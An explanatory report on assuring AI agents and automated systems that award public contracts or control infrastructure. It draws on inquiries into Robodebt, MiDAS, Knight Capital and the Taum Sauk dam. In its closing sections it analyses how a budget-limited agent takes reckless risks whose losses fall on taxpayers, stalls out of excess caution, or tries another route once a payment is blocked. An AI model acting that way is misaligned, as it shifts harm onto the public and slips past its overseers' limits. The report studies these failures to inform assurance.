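# Assurance for autonomous systems that allocate public funds or run critical infrastructure

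## What are these systems, and what does it mean to assure them?

An autonomous system is software that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Governments and utilities have begun to use such systems for work that officials and control-room staff used to do, some of which involves moving public money or keeping an essential service running. Assurance means using argument and evidence to justify confidence that a system will behave acceptably in a stated use.

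A ministry that needs new boilers in 400 schools might give the job to an AI agent, an autonomous system that is built on a language model and acts through tools such as databases and payment interfaces. The agent drafts the tender, reads the bids, checks each company against the tax and business registers, scores the offers and awards the contract. On a power grid, when a storm brings down a transmission line, an automated controller reads the sensors, works out which remaining lines can carry the extra load, and opens and closes switches to reroute power to the affected towns within seconds.

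The boiler agent and the grid controller have little in common as engineering, but they pose similar risks. Other people bear the consequences of their decisions. Taxpayers pay for the boilers, and households lose power if the rerouting overloads a second line. Both systems make decisions faster than a person could check them, and some of their mistakes are hard to reverse. A contractor that has spent its advance payment and gone bankrupt will not return the money, and restoring power after a regional blackout can take days.

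### Advising, acting with approval, acting alone

Software can advise people, act with their approval, or act alone, and press releases about "AI in government" rarely make clear which. Software that advises produces a forecast, a ranking or a recommendation, and a person decides and acts. Software that acts with approval prepares an action, such as a completed contract or a switching order, and carries it out once a person agrees. When software acts alone, people learn of the action afterwards, from a log or from the result. Only software that acts alone is strictly autonomous, though approval means little if the approver gets hundreds of requests a day and has no time to read them.

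The scale applies to actions rather than products. The boiler agent might act alone when it fetches a company's tax certificate but only advise on which company should win. Ordinary rule-following software can also act alone on public money. Albeu's *Kosovo prepares to modernize public procurement as signed contracts fall* (2026) describes how Kosovo's electronic procurement system checks the treasury's records for available money while an official prepares a tender. When the tender goes out, the system reserves the funds so that nobody can spend them on anything else. Osman Vishaj, who chairs the board of the procurement regulator, credits this link to the treasury with a 30 to 35 per cent fall in the number of contracts authorities signed in the first nine months of 2026, compared with the same months of 2025. The figure doesn't distinguish between contracts the state could not afford and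 useful ones that were held up.

Most AI in procurement mainly gives advice. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) cites a 2025 OECD mapping in which 54 per cent of the AI models supported planning before a tender, 31 per cent supported the tender itself and 4 per cent supported operations afterwards. Brazil's federal comptroller, for instance, runs a tool called Alice that looks for signs of fraud. AI can also advise at the top of government. On 2 September 2026 the United Arab Emirates unveiled a Cabinet AI Advisor made up of 32 specialised assistants. According to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026), these assistants analyse policies and legislation and give ministers a recommendation on each subject.

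### The Emirati target

The same government has announced the most ambitious plan to let AI systems act alone. In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister, set a target of moving half of federal government sectors, services and operations to "agentic AI" within two years. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". Ministers and directors general learned at the same time that their performance reviews would depend partly on how fast they adopted the technology.

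The government has announced progress quickly since then. On 12 May the project team was still identifying requirements, according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026). On 18 May the cabinet approved a list of services for the first phase and a plan to train 80,000 employees, according to state news agency WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026). Two days later the government launched the first agents, for tax auditing, procurement, customer service and technical support. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) presents them mostly as help for staff, with the procurement agent supporting purchasing teams and the tax agent improving the checking of data. The technical-support agent, which is to manage IT services, comes closest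 to acting alone.

The first phase had ended by September. It covered training, a review of government services and a choice of priorities, with selected projects to go live in the next phase, according to Novinata.bg's *ОАЕ разширяват използването на Agentic AI в държавното управление*, a Bulgarian report that draws on WAM. On 25 November 2026 the cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared technical platform, FedAI. Reports of the approval use softer wording, though this may only be due to translation. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) gives the aim as a transition to "models supported by Agentic AI" across half of government operations, services and procedures, and The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) calls the technology "assistive AI". On 27 November, when 17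 technology partners joined FedAI, the crown prince of Dubai repeated the 50 per cent goal, according to Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* (2026).

The definition of an agentic system matters more than the 50 per cent target. Gulf News' *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations to be powered* reports that a self-assessment against technical and operational criteria will help determine whether a system counts as agentic. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of the finance company Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that 50 per cent is achievable if AI-assisted services count, especially simple, high-volume ones. He added that trust, governance and accountability still hold back full autonomy in complex areas. The strategy's other published goals include halving the time government operations take and improving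 the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90 per cent. None of the goals that WAM and Gokulan list is a limit on losses.

### Who signs the award in Albania?

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an avatar in traditional dress, as a minister responsible for public procurement. According to McGill International Review's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*, Diella began as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's online services portal. Its record so far comes from that job, and in November 2026 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reported a total of more than 3 million interactions and more than 160,000 documents.

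The announced powers are much larger. Rama said at a press conference in about May 2026 that Diella would collect company data from more than 40 public registries and take over drafting specifications, calculating the maximum budget, and reviewing and evaluating offers, according to the transcript in Media and Information Agency's *Albania records positive progress in Public Procurement*. By then, experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications and the World Bank had raised no objection, but nobody had built the system. Rama had said on 30 March that the process should be complete in 2027, according to NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026). Work on the system was only beginning in November 2026, and Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* describes two more modest tasks for the AI: risk analysis and document preparation. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports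 that Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on particular procurement processes alongside Diella, and promised that anyone with concerns could check the process by hand.

So people sign the award, and the government says this will continue. Rama has said that a very high percentage of the process would involve no humans, but in the same speech, reported in Telegrafi's *Albania, the first in the region to modernize public procurement*, he guaranteed that the final decision would always stay with the relevant committees. Brojka lists the uses that 2024 amendments to the procurement law allow: help with drafting tender documents, support for electronic auctions and purchasing systems, monitoring of contracts, and automatic freezing and unfreezing of a tender when a bidder complains. The list does not include awarding contracts. Automatic freezing deserves more attention than it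 has had, because a freeze affects bidders and whoever is waiting for the boilers. Brojka also understood, in May 2026, that the state's IT agency would buy a separate system for procurement, in which case the Diella that citizens talk to might never handle a bid.

The Constitutional Court has since described Diella in similar terms, as a platform without legal personality or the capacity to act independently, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). Responsibility for anything an institution does through AI stays with the official or body that holds the power in law, and institutions must be able to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data. The decision, made on 8 October 2026 and published on 9 November, rejected a request by 39 opposition deputies to strike down parts of the decrees behind the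 virtual minister, largely on procedural grounds. Two judges dissented, arguing that a minister has to be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, and that presenting software as one is more than a matter of image, according to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026).

### Energy equipment

The energy sector has clearer examples of software that controls equipment directly, though this software is usually narrower than a language model. Grid operators in the United States and elsewhere already use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, according to RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*. In commercial and industrial buildings, some AI controllers adjust heating and cooling to hold a temperature with less energy, and others shift consumption to cheaper hours. These controllers act by themselves many times a day, but each works within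 one building, and a bad setting is usually easy to reverse. A controller that reroutes power for a region would act with the same autonomy, but its mistakes could do far more harm.

Large utilities are more cautious with newer tools. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) describes applications that include forecasting demand and advising on which equipment to repair first, and in both the AI's role is advisory. Utilities don't use these tools more widely because the outputs can be uneven or impossible to audit. One expert told Wilden that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why".

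### The case for automation

The argument for letting software act is strongest where delay causes harm. Supply and demand on a grid must match at every moment. When a line fails, operators need minutes to hours to diagnose the problem with incomplete information and re-switch the network, and the failure may spread in the meantime. Mulligan, in *The power grid is breaking. Can it fix itself?*, gives this as the main reason for "self-healing" tools that find a fault, isolate it and reroute power automatically. Human caution can also cause harm. In December 2025 the utility Xcel Energy cut off power to nearly 50,000 people in Colorado for several days because it feared that high winds would bring down lines and start fires. Mulligan grants that the decision may have been right, since a fire after a similar windstorm in 2021 destroyed 1,084 homes, but sees it as a sign that the grid has no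 more targeted way to protect itself. Operators can also assess only a few of the billions of possible states of a grid, according to Larson (2026) in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, an article on the US Department of Energy's funding of AI tools to support operators.

In RAND's model of one bitterly cold week in Europe, the heating-and-cooling controllers more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10 per cent. Shifting consumption to other hours improved reserves but barely changed prices, and automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing. Good results from individual controllers do not guarantee a good result for the grid. In separate RAND simulations, the grid's overall performance began to decline as more of its operators gained AI, because operators without it struggled to respond to moves they had not expected.

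Automating procurement is meant to reduce delay and leave fewer openings for corruption. Rama argues that if software takes a company's records straight from the registries, no official can tamper with them on the way. According to Brojka, Albanian prosecutors have charged 30 former senior officials in corruption-related cases, with ten convictions. Slow procedures cost money even when everyone is honest. Rama quoted the European Court of Auditors as finding that the average length of procurement procedures in the EU had grown by around 50 per cent, and that more than 40 per cent of tenders over ten years had drawn only one bidder.

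But people still influence a process after software replaces the officials in the middle of it. Brojka points out that a model trained on the records of rigged tenders will go on favouring the same bidders and will make the result look impartial. Whoever builds the system also gains influence over it, and 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, which relays the work of an investigative reporting network, reports that the agency that created Diella was itself under investigation over rigged tenders. Software has already done harm with public money, as in the case Brojka mentions of Dutch tools that discriminated among applicants for social aid. These problems don't defeat the case for automation, because a fair test compares the system with the office or control room it would replace, including any bribes and delays there.

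### Risk, in one example

Suppose the boiler agent has narrowed its choice to two bids. Bid A, from an established firm, will almost certainly save the ministry €1 million against its budget. Bid B, from a firm with weak finances, has a 99% chance of saving €2 million. There is a 1% chance that the firm collapses in midwinter, and emergency repairs and closed schools cost €50 million.

The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For A that is €1 million. For B it is 0.99 × €2 million − 0.01 × €50 million = €1.48 million, so B is the better bid on average by almost half a million euros. Tail risk is the risk from the rare, worst outcomes. B has a 1% chance of losing €50 million, which its expected value alone does not show.

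Risk attitude describes how a decision-maker trades a higher average against a wider spread of results. A risk-neutral agent looks only at the average and picks B. A risk-averse agent may well give up the €480,000 and pick A, while a risk-seeking one would accept a somewhat lower average to get a wider spread. Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk that an organisation, here the ministry, is willing to take to reach its aims. The ministry might rule that no single contract may carry more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing over €10 million, which would exclude B whatever the agent's attitude. Without such a rule, the agent's attitude determines the choice, and quite possibly nobody chose that attitude.

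Suppose the agent faces the same choice 100 times and always takes B. If the failures are independent, the expected saving is €148 million, compared with €100 million for always taking A, and the chance of an overall loss is about 2 per cent, most often a loss of €8 million. Now suppose the failures share one cause, such as a tendency to misread a certain kind of company account. The expected saving is still €148 million, but the agent now has a 99 per cent chance of saving €200 million and a 1 per cent chance of losing €5 billion. One model used everywhere could easily misread a hundred sets of accounts in the same way, which a hundred officials would be unlikely to do.

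The arithmetic alone doesn't show whether taking B is reckless. A risk is reckless if it carries a chance of severe loss that the people who bear it would not accept for the potential gain. Here, those people are taxpayers, parents and children in cold classrooms.

An assurance case for the boiler agent would be a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it is acceptably safe for awarding this kind of contract. It would have to cover what the agent can commit the ministry to, how it behaves when it meets a bid like B, what happens when its choice is rejected, and who can find out afterwards why it chose as it did. The ministry's risk appetite determines what counts as acceptably safe, and the evidence has to be relevant to awarding this kind of contract. Three million exchanges on a services portal, for example, are very weak evidence about scoring bids.

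## What has gone wrong when software controlled public money or infrastructure?

Governments and utilities let software act alone long before language models existed, and official inquiries have examined some of the worst results. The harm arose in three ways. Some systems repeated a small error across thousands of people or contracts. One trading system lost money faster than its owners could work out how to stop it. At a hydroelectric plant, people set a physical limit in the wrong place and loose sensors gave wrong water levels. Most of these systems were simple programs following a fixed rule, and few of the failures came from people knowingly taking a risk.

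### A small error, repeated

Australia's Department of Human Services used a scheme popularly known as Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight. The department took each person's annual income from tax records, and the software divided it by 26 to estimate their fortnightly income. If the estimate differed from what the person had reported, the software automatically raised a debt, as Information Age describes.

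Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work, claims a benefit and truthfully reports no income. The year's A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would find A$1,000 of unreported income in every fortnight on the benefit and demand repayment of money the student was entitled to. Peter Whiteford, the professor who analysed the scheme's data for the public inquiry, explained in The Conversation that averaging assumes stable earnings all year. Many people on benefits don't have stable earnings, and students are especially unlikely to, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

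Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The government wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it, according to the judge's figures in The Mandarin's *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds*. Information Age reports that more people, 526,000, received debt notices. The average claim was about A$4,000, a lot for someone on benefits but too little to stand out in a national budget. The inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In June 2026 the court approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, and The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

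The planners also wrongly assumed that mismatches in earlier years' records meant there were large debts still to recover. Self-Employed Australia, an advocacy group, has published extracts from the inquiry's report explaining the error. A mismatch doesn't prove an overpayment, and staff had probably already found most of the real overpayments when they reviewed about 20,000 mismatched files for each of those years.

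Several checks detected the fault. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that tribunal members ruled against income averaging in numerous cases and oversight agencies held several inquiries, but the scheme continued. Whiteford told ANU Reporter that he had warned about averaging in 2017 and had thought at the time that "they can't possibly have done that". Nobody who could have stopped the software did so in response. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, recommended that the agency identify tribunal rulings that raise significant legal questions and bring them to senior officials. It also recommended that departments make the rules behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit such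 systems.

Michigan's unemployment agency made much the same mistake with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), a $47 million system that decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud. The agency averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter and used the result as evidence that the person had worked in weeks for which they had reported no wages. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017). Records that the Detroit Free Press obtained, described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, also point to a problem with importing data, which meant the system often accused people without all the information it needed.

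Between late 2013 and mid-2015 MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud. A state review of some of these cases found that 93 per cent of the computer's determinations were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The error rate was lower in a later batch, from which the agency had reviewed 14,454 cases by May 2017 and overturned 47.5 per cent. The agency had averaged wages in 72 per cent of the cases it overturned. MiDAS wrongly accused at least 20,000 people. Some faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, as FOX 17 (2016) reported, and the agency later began refunding more than $20.8 million.

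For nearly two years nobody actively supervised the system's fraud findings. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time. According to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the fraud finding survived in only 8 per cent of appeals. Tracking that rate from the start would probably have revealed the problem within months. The agency stopped automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and gave the job to trained staff.

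Robodebt's designers got the arithmetic wrong for everyone with uneven earnings, whereas the Dutch childcare benefits system directed suspicion at particular groups. In an opinion article, former policymakers Ramos and Stojmenova Duh describe a self-learning system that treated dual nationality and foreign-sounding names as signs of risk. It wrongly accused roughly 35,000 families of fraud, and the scandal brought down the government. In all three countries, the state left people to prove that they owed nothing.

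### An AI tool that misread contracts

A more recent case, at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, is the only one of the five main cases that involved a language model. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, wanted to find contracts that the veterans' department could cancel. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of government or health care, built a tool to find them in March, the day after he joined, according to the AI Incident Database. The tool fed contracts to a language model and labelled those that looked inessential "MUNCHABLE".

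According to ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, Lavingia told the model to mark anything that was not "directly supporting patient care". This rule is hard to apply to services that support care indirectly. Hospitals can't work without an internet connection, for example, but the tool marked internet services for cancellation. The Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reprints part of the instructions, which exempted computer systems that directly support patient care but left the model to decide which ones those were.

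ProPublica found that the model also incorrectly valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. At that value, the contracts would have totaled more than $34 billion. Comparing the values with the department's payment records would have exposed the error quickly.

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts but did not cancel any by itself. Lavingia, who left DOGE after nearly two months, has admitted mistakes and discourages people from using the code to make final decisions. How much harm the tool did is uncertain. Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee counted 655 cancelled contracts, but that total includes cancellations in which the tool may have played no part. Lawmakers from both chambers complained that the department's own lists were incomplete and inaccurate, according to ProPublica. Australia's courts could count the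 people affected by income averaging, but without a complete list of cancelled contracts, nobody outside the department can count how many the tool affected.

### A rapid run of losses

The US stockbroking firm Knight Capital lost private money in 2012, but the case shows how fast software can run up a loss when no overall cap stops it. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, the SEC, traces the loss to code that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier.

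Knight's software split each customer order into smaller orders and sent those to the exchanges. An old function called Power Peg had once done this job, with a counter that stopped it when the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg without it. In late July 2012 a technician installing new code on the firm's eight servers missed one. The new code reused a setting that had formerly switched Power Peg on. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but the setting started Power Peg on the eighth. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders to the exchanges after the customers' orders had been filled.

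The server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted trades, but nobody had connected it to the software that sent the orders. The firm's positions grew to more than 3,000 times the limit. The main monitoring tool recorded trades only after they had happened, fell behind when trading was heavy, and sent no alerts. It also did not display the limits, so anyone watching had to remember them. Knight could have built an automatic stop, because another part of the firm already had one for some of its trading strategies.

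Knight's staff missed an early warning and then made the problem worse. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not designed those messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff noticed the growing positions at the opening, but the firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Technicians tried to fix the system while it was still trading by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

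When Knight reviewed its controls the year before, its compliance staff listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. In October 2011 the firm lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used leftover test data, and it fixed only the system involved. An assurance case for the boiler agent could have the same weakness if it listed working spending controls but left out what the agent could do if it went wrong in a way nobody had planned for.

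### A physical limit, set and measured wrongly

The Taum Sauk plant in Missouri, owned by the utility AmerenUE, stores energy by pumping water up to a mountaintop reservoir, usually at night, and letting it run back down through turbines when the grid needs power. In 2005 operators ran the pumps remotely from another dam, and automatic controls at the site could stop the pumps when the reservoir was full. The reservoir had no spillway, the channel that lets excess water escape safely from most dams.

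The controls' main rule was to stop the first pump when the water reached 1,592 feet above sea level and the second at 1,594 feet. The lowest part of the wall stood at 1,597 feet, so the rule should have left three feet to spare. Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006), in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*, the report of an independent panel for the federal energy regulator, explain why it did not.

The sensors measured the water level by the pressure of the water above them. In 2004 the utility had lined the reservoir to stop leaks, and its engineers did not want to drill holes in the new liner, so they hung the sensor pipes from cables instead of bolting them to the wall. Currents from the pumps bent the pipes, which pulled the sensors upwards. With less water above them, the sensors' readings were too low.

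At 4:39 a.m. on 14 December 2005, the first pump stopped automatically. At 5:15 a remote operator stopped the second by hand, just before the automatic shutdown would have, when the display read 1,593.7 feet. The real level was probably about four feet higher, and water was already pouring over the lowest parts of the wall. The embankment gave way and the reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes, sending more than 5 million cubic metres of water through a state park and a campground. The operator had followed the rule, but the display and the automatic controls used the same wrong readings.

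Two backup probes could have stopped the pumps independently on contact with water. They were installed at about 1,596 feet, but by the time of the accident someone had raised the upper one to about 1,597.7 feet. That was higher than the top of the wall in 33 places, so the reservoir would overflow before the water reached that probe. Engineers had also changed the program. At first either probe could stop the pumps, but after the change both had to stay wet for 60 seconds.

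The new control system had been running for 13 months, and its faults had been visible for at least the last 11 weeks. On 27 September staff climbed onto their vehicle and saw that the water was four inches from the top of the wall. They adjusted the readings by 0.4 feet, and in October, after noticing that the pipes had moved, they lowered the shutdown levels by two feet. Someone noted in an internal email that month that the backup probes should have reacted on 27 September. But the sensors kept moving, and almost nobody was checking the reservoir by eye. By 13 December the sensors read 4.2 feet too low.

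Hendron and colleagues count the lack of a spillway among the most important causes. A spillway large enough for the flow from both pumps would have prevented the disaster even with faulty sensors and probes, because it works without measurements or software.

The panel could not find out when or why someone had raised the probes. According to a later state police report, employees told investigators that the probes sat so high that the water never touched them (St. Louis Public Radio, *Ameren moved sensors on Taum Sauk reservoir*, 2007). The Associated Press account in the Southeast Missourian adds that the motive was to keep the plant running at full capacity. The October email gives a more innocent motive, which was to prevent normal waves from setting off false alarms. If the police account is right, staff accepted a small chance of flooding the valley in order to generate more electricity,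 which makes this the closest of the five cases to a deliberate gamble.

### Lessons for AI agents

None of these programs weighed a possible gain against a chance of severe loss. Robodebt and MiDAS compared averages, Knight's software sent orders, and Taum Sauk's controls compared a water level with a number. Any reckless risks were taken by people. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese, as prime minister, quoted the Royal Commission's judgement that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". The cases therefore provide little evidence about risk attitude, and an AI agent that must choose between a safe bid and a risky one faces a kind of decision that none of these programs had to make.

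These cases are much better evidence about the checks around a system. A spending limit that can't block the next order is useless whether old code or an AI agent sends it. A backup water-level probe mounted above the top of a reservoir wall can't prevent an overflow, whatever controls the pumps. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun summed up the Royal Commission's message as "there should have been a human in the loop". Robodebt and MiDAS support that view, but Knight and Taum Sauk show how little a person may add. Knight's staff watched the losses grow without knowing how to stop them, and the operator at Taum Sauk trusted a false reading.

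AI agents also create problems that these inquiries had no reason to study. Income averaging applied the same rule to everyone, so once investigators understood it, they could work out which debts were wrong. A language model may read one contract correctly and misread the next, so somebody may have to check each decision separately. An agent whose payment fails may also try another route, whereas a pump controller can't look for a way around its shutdown level. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh add that each decision an agent makes builds on the last, so nobody can trace the cause of harm by the time it appears. They conclude that the Emirati plan to hand half of government services to such agents is reckless.

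These cases can't show how often automation fails, or whether the staff it replaced made fewer mistakes. Inquiries examine systems that failed, but similar software must have run for years without serious trouble at many benefit offices, trading firms and reservoirs.

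## Why would a system with a budget take reckless risks?

A system that weighs possible gains against losses can take reckless risks even when its code works as intended. The cause may be the quantity its designers told it to maximise, a limit on how much the system itself can lose, a deadline, or a loss that nobody counted.

### Betting the whole budget

Suppose an agent manages a €1 million fund and can bet any part of it in each round of a gamble. It has a 60 per cent chance of winning the amount it bet and a 40 per cent chance of losing that amount. Each euro bet gains 20 cents on average, so an agent that maximises expected value bets the whole fund in every round.

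After ten rounds the expected value of the fund is €6.2 million, because it grows by 20 per cent a round and 1.2¹⁰ is about 6.2. But a single loss empties the fund, and the chance of winning all ten rounds is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If that happens, the fund holds just over €1 billion, which accounts for the entire expected value. In the other 99.4 per cent of cases it holds nothing. *On Kelly Betting* (2017) points out that even with a slight advantage, the largest permitted stake has the highest expected value.

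Kelly's *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956) gives a safer rule, which maximises the long-run growth rate of the gambler's money instead of its average. If the gambler stakes a fraction f of the money each time, wins with probability q and loses with probability p, the growth rate is q log(1 + f) + p log(1 − f). This is highest when f = 2q − 1, which is 20 per cent here. A win then multiplies the fund by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. Ten rounds with six wins and four losses, the typical result, turn €1 million into €1.22 million. The average over all possible runs is €1.48 million, about a quarter of the all-or-nothing agent's average.

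An agent can stake somewhat more than Kelly's fraction without being ruined, but not a lot more. *On Pareto theory of circulation of elites* (2014) gives a theorem that ruin is almost sure when the stake exceeds a certain fraction of the fund, even with favourable odds. For this gamble that fraction is about 39 per cent. An agent that stakes half its fund each round will eventually lose nearly all of it, although the fund's expected value grows by 10 per cent a round.

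People are not reliably better at this. Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave $25 each to 61 people, mostly finance and economics students and young finance professionals, and let them bet for half an hour on a coin they knew had a 60 per cent chance of heads. Of these players, 28 per cent lost nearly everything, and 18 of the 61 staked all their money on one flip. Betting a steady 10 to 20 per cent of their money on each flip would have given them a 95 per cent chance of reaching the maximum payout of $250, but only 21 per cent reached it.

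Kelly's rule does not settle how much risk is acceptable. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) recounts the economist Paul Samuelson's objection that no single strategy can be best for every attitude to risk, and Haghani and Dewey note that following the rule means taking more risk than most people would tolerate. Kelly also limited the rule to gamblers who can reinvest their winnings. He wrote that someone with a fixed one-dollar bet each week should instead maximise the expected value of each bet.

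A lot of public purchasing is more like betting a dollar a week. A ministry that awards separate boiler contracts doesn't risk the savings from one on the next. Expected value is a fair guide for such a ministry as long as no single failure can use up the whole budget and the failures don't share a cause.

### Losses that stop at zero

Under limited liability, a decision-maker's losses are capped and others bear the rest. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can make an agent reckless even if its designers never asked it to take risks. The paper adapts a model from *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022), in which a player has to stop as soon as the budget runs out.

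In the adapted model an agent has a budget b, and each action brings a reward R that adds to the budget or reduces it. If the budget reaches zero, the task ends. The agent can't lose more than it has, so it plans with a "clipped" reward, equal to R or −b, whichever is larger. The value of an action has two parts:

value = expected clipped reward now + expected value of continuing with whatever budget is left

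The clipped reward encourages risk because it leaves out the part of any loss that exceeds the budget. But an agent that runs out of budget earns nothing afterwards, so the value of continuing gives it a reason to be cautious.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues illustrate this with an AI assistant whose budget is the user's patience, measured in points. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer, or give a very detailed one that occasionally goes badly wrong.

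| Action | Possible results | True average | Apparent average with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90%: +10; 10%: −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 95%: +10; 5%: −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The true average of the very detailed answer is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. With a budget of 10, the agent counts the loss of 100 as a loss of only 10, so it calculates an average of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. This clipping raises the moderate answer's average by only 1 point. With one round left, the agent therefore chooses the very detailed answer, and if it fails, someone else bears the other 90 points of the loss. The agent would make the same choice with any budget below 50.

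The boiler agent could make this mistake with public money. Suppose the weak firm's collapse would cost €150 million instead of €50 million. Bid B would then be worth €480,000 on average, less than half as much as Bid A. But if the agent's task ends once it has lost €5 million, it will value Bid B at 0.99 × €2 million − 0.01 × €5 million = €1.93 million, and choose it.

Another of their examples is a three-round game that starts with $1. A silver coin always pays $1, and a golden coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, so its average payoff is zero. The agent does best by starting with the golden coin, which gives an expected final balance of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver. In a ten-round game, it does better by starting with silver.

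### When the same model makes an agent too cautious

A system with a small budget tends to be reckless when the task is nearly over but cautious when many rounds remain. Suppose the assistant has 10 points and 200 rounds to go. At 7 points a round, it could earn up to 1,400 more points, so a 5 per cent chance of ending the conversation means an expected loss of about 70. The assistant could instead ask for more detail eleven times in a row, until it has 21 points and can survive one dissatisfied reply. It would give up about 66 points that moderate answers would have earned, which is less than 70, so it is slightly better to keep asking.

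This caution is excessive if the people the agent works for could top up its budget. A maintenance agent with little money left in the spring might put off a worthwhile repair to avoid running out, even though the utility would have paid for it.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that a larger penalty for the disastrous outcome does not solve the problem. An agent with 10 points counts a loss of 1,000 as a loss of 10, just as it would a loss of 100.

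One proposal is to add a bonus to the results of a safer action. This is certain to work only if the safer and risky actions have no possible results in common. Asking for more detail meets that condition, and with one round left, a bonus of just over 8 points would make the agent ask. This would prevent the disaster, but the user would get an action worth 1 when one worth 7 was available. A bonus for satisfying users wouldn't make the agent choose the moderate answer either, because the very detailed answer satisfies users more often.

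Another option is to make the agent plan further ahead. In the assistant example, the agent stops choosing the risky, very detailed answer once its planning horizon reaches between 100 and 200 rounds. With a budget of 10, however, no horizon leads it to the moderate answer, because a loss of 20 and a loss of 100 both end the conversation, and the very detailed answer fails half as often as the moderate one. A longer horizon can only make the agent more likely to ask for more detail. An explicit weight on avoiding ruin, as in *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024), has the same weakness here, since the moderate answer is the most likely of the three to cause ruin.

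A large enough budget solves the problem in the model, because the agent then chooses the action with the highest true average. But the proof relies on a budget that covers the worst possible loss in every remaining round, and a ministry may not want to give an agent that much money to improve its judgement. The model is also simpler than any real agency, with one resource and a perfectly rational agent that knows all the probabilities.

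### A target and a deadline

Suppose the ministry tells the boiler agent to save €2 million by the end of the year and judges it only on whether it succeeds. Bid A will save €1 million, which misses the target. Bid B has a 99 per cent chance of meeting it. The agent would still choose Bid B if that chance were 10 per cent and a collapse cost €500 million, because missing the target by any amount counts as the same failure.

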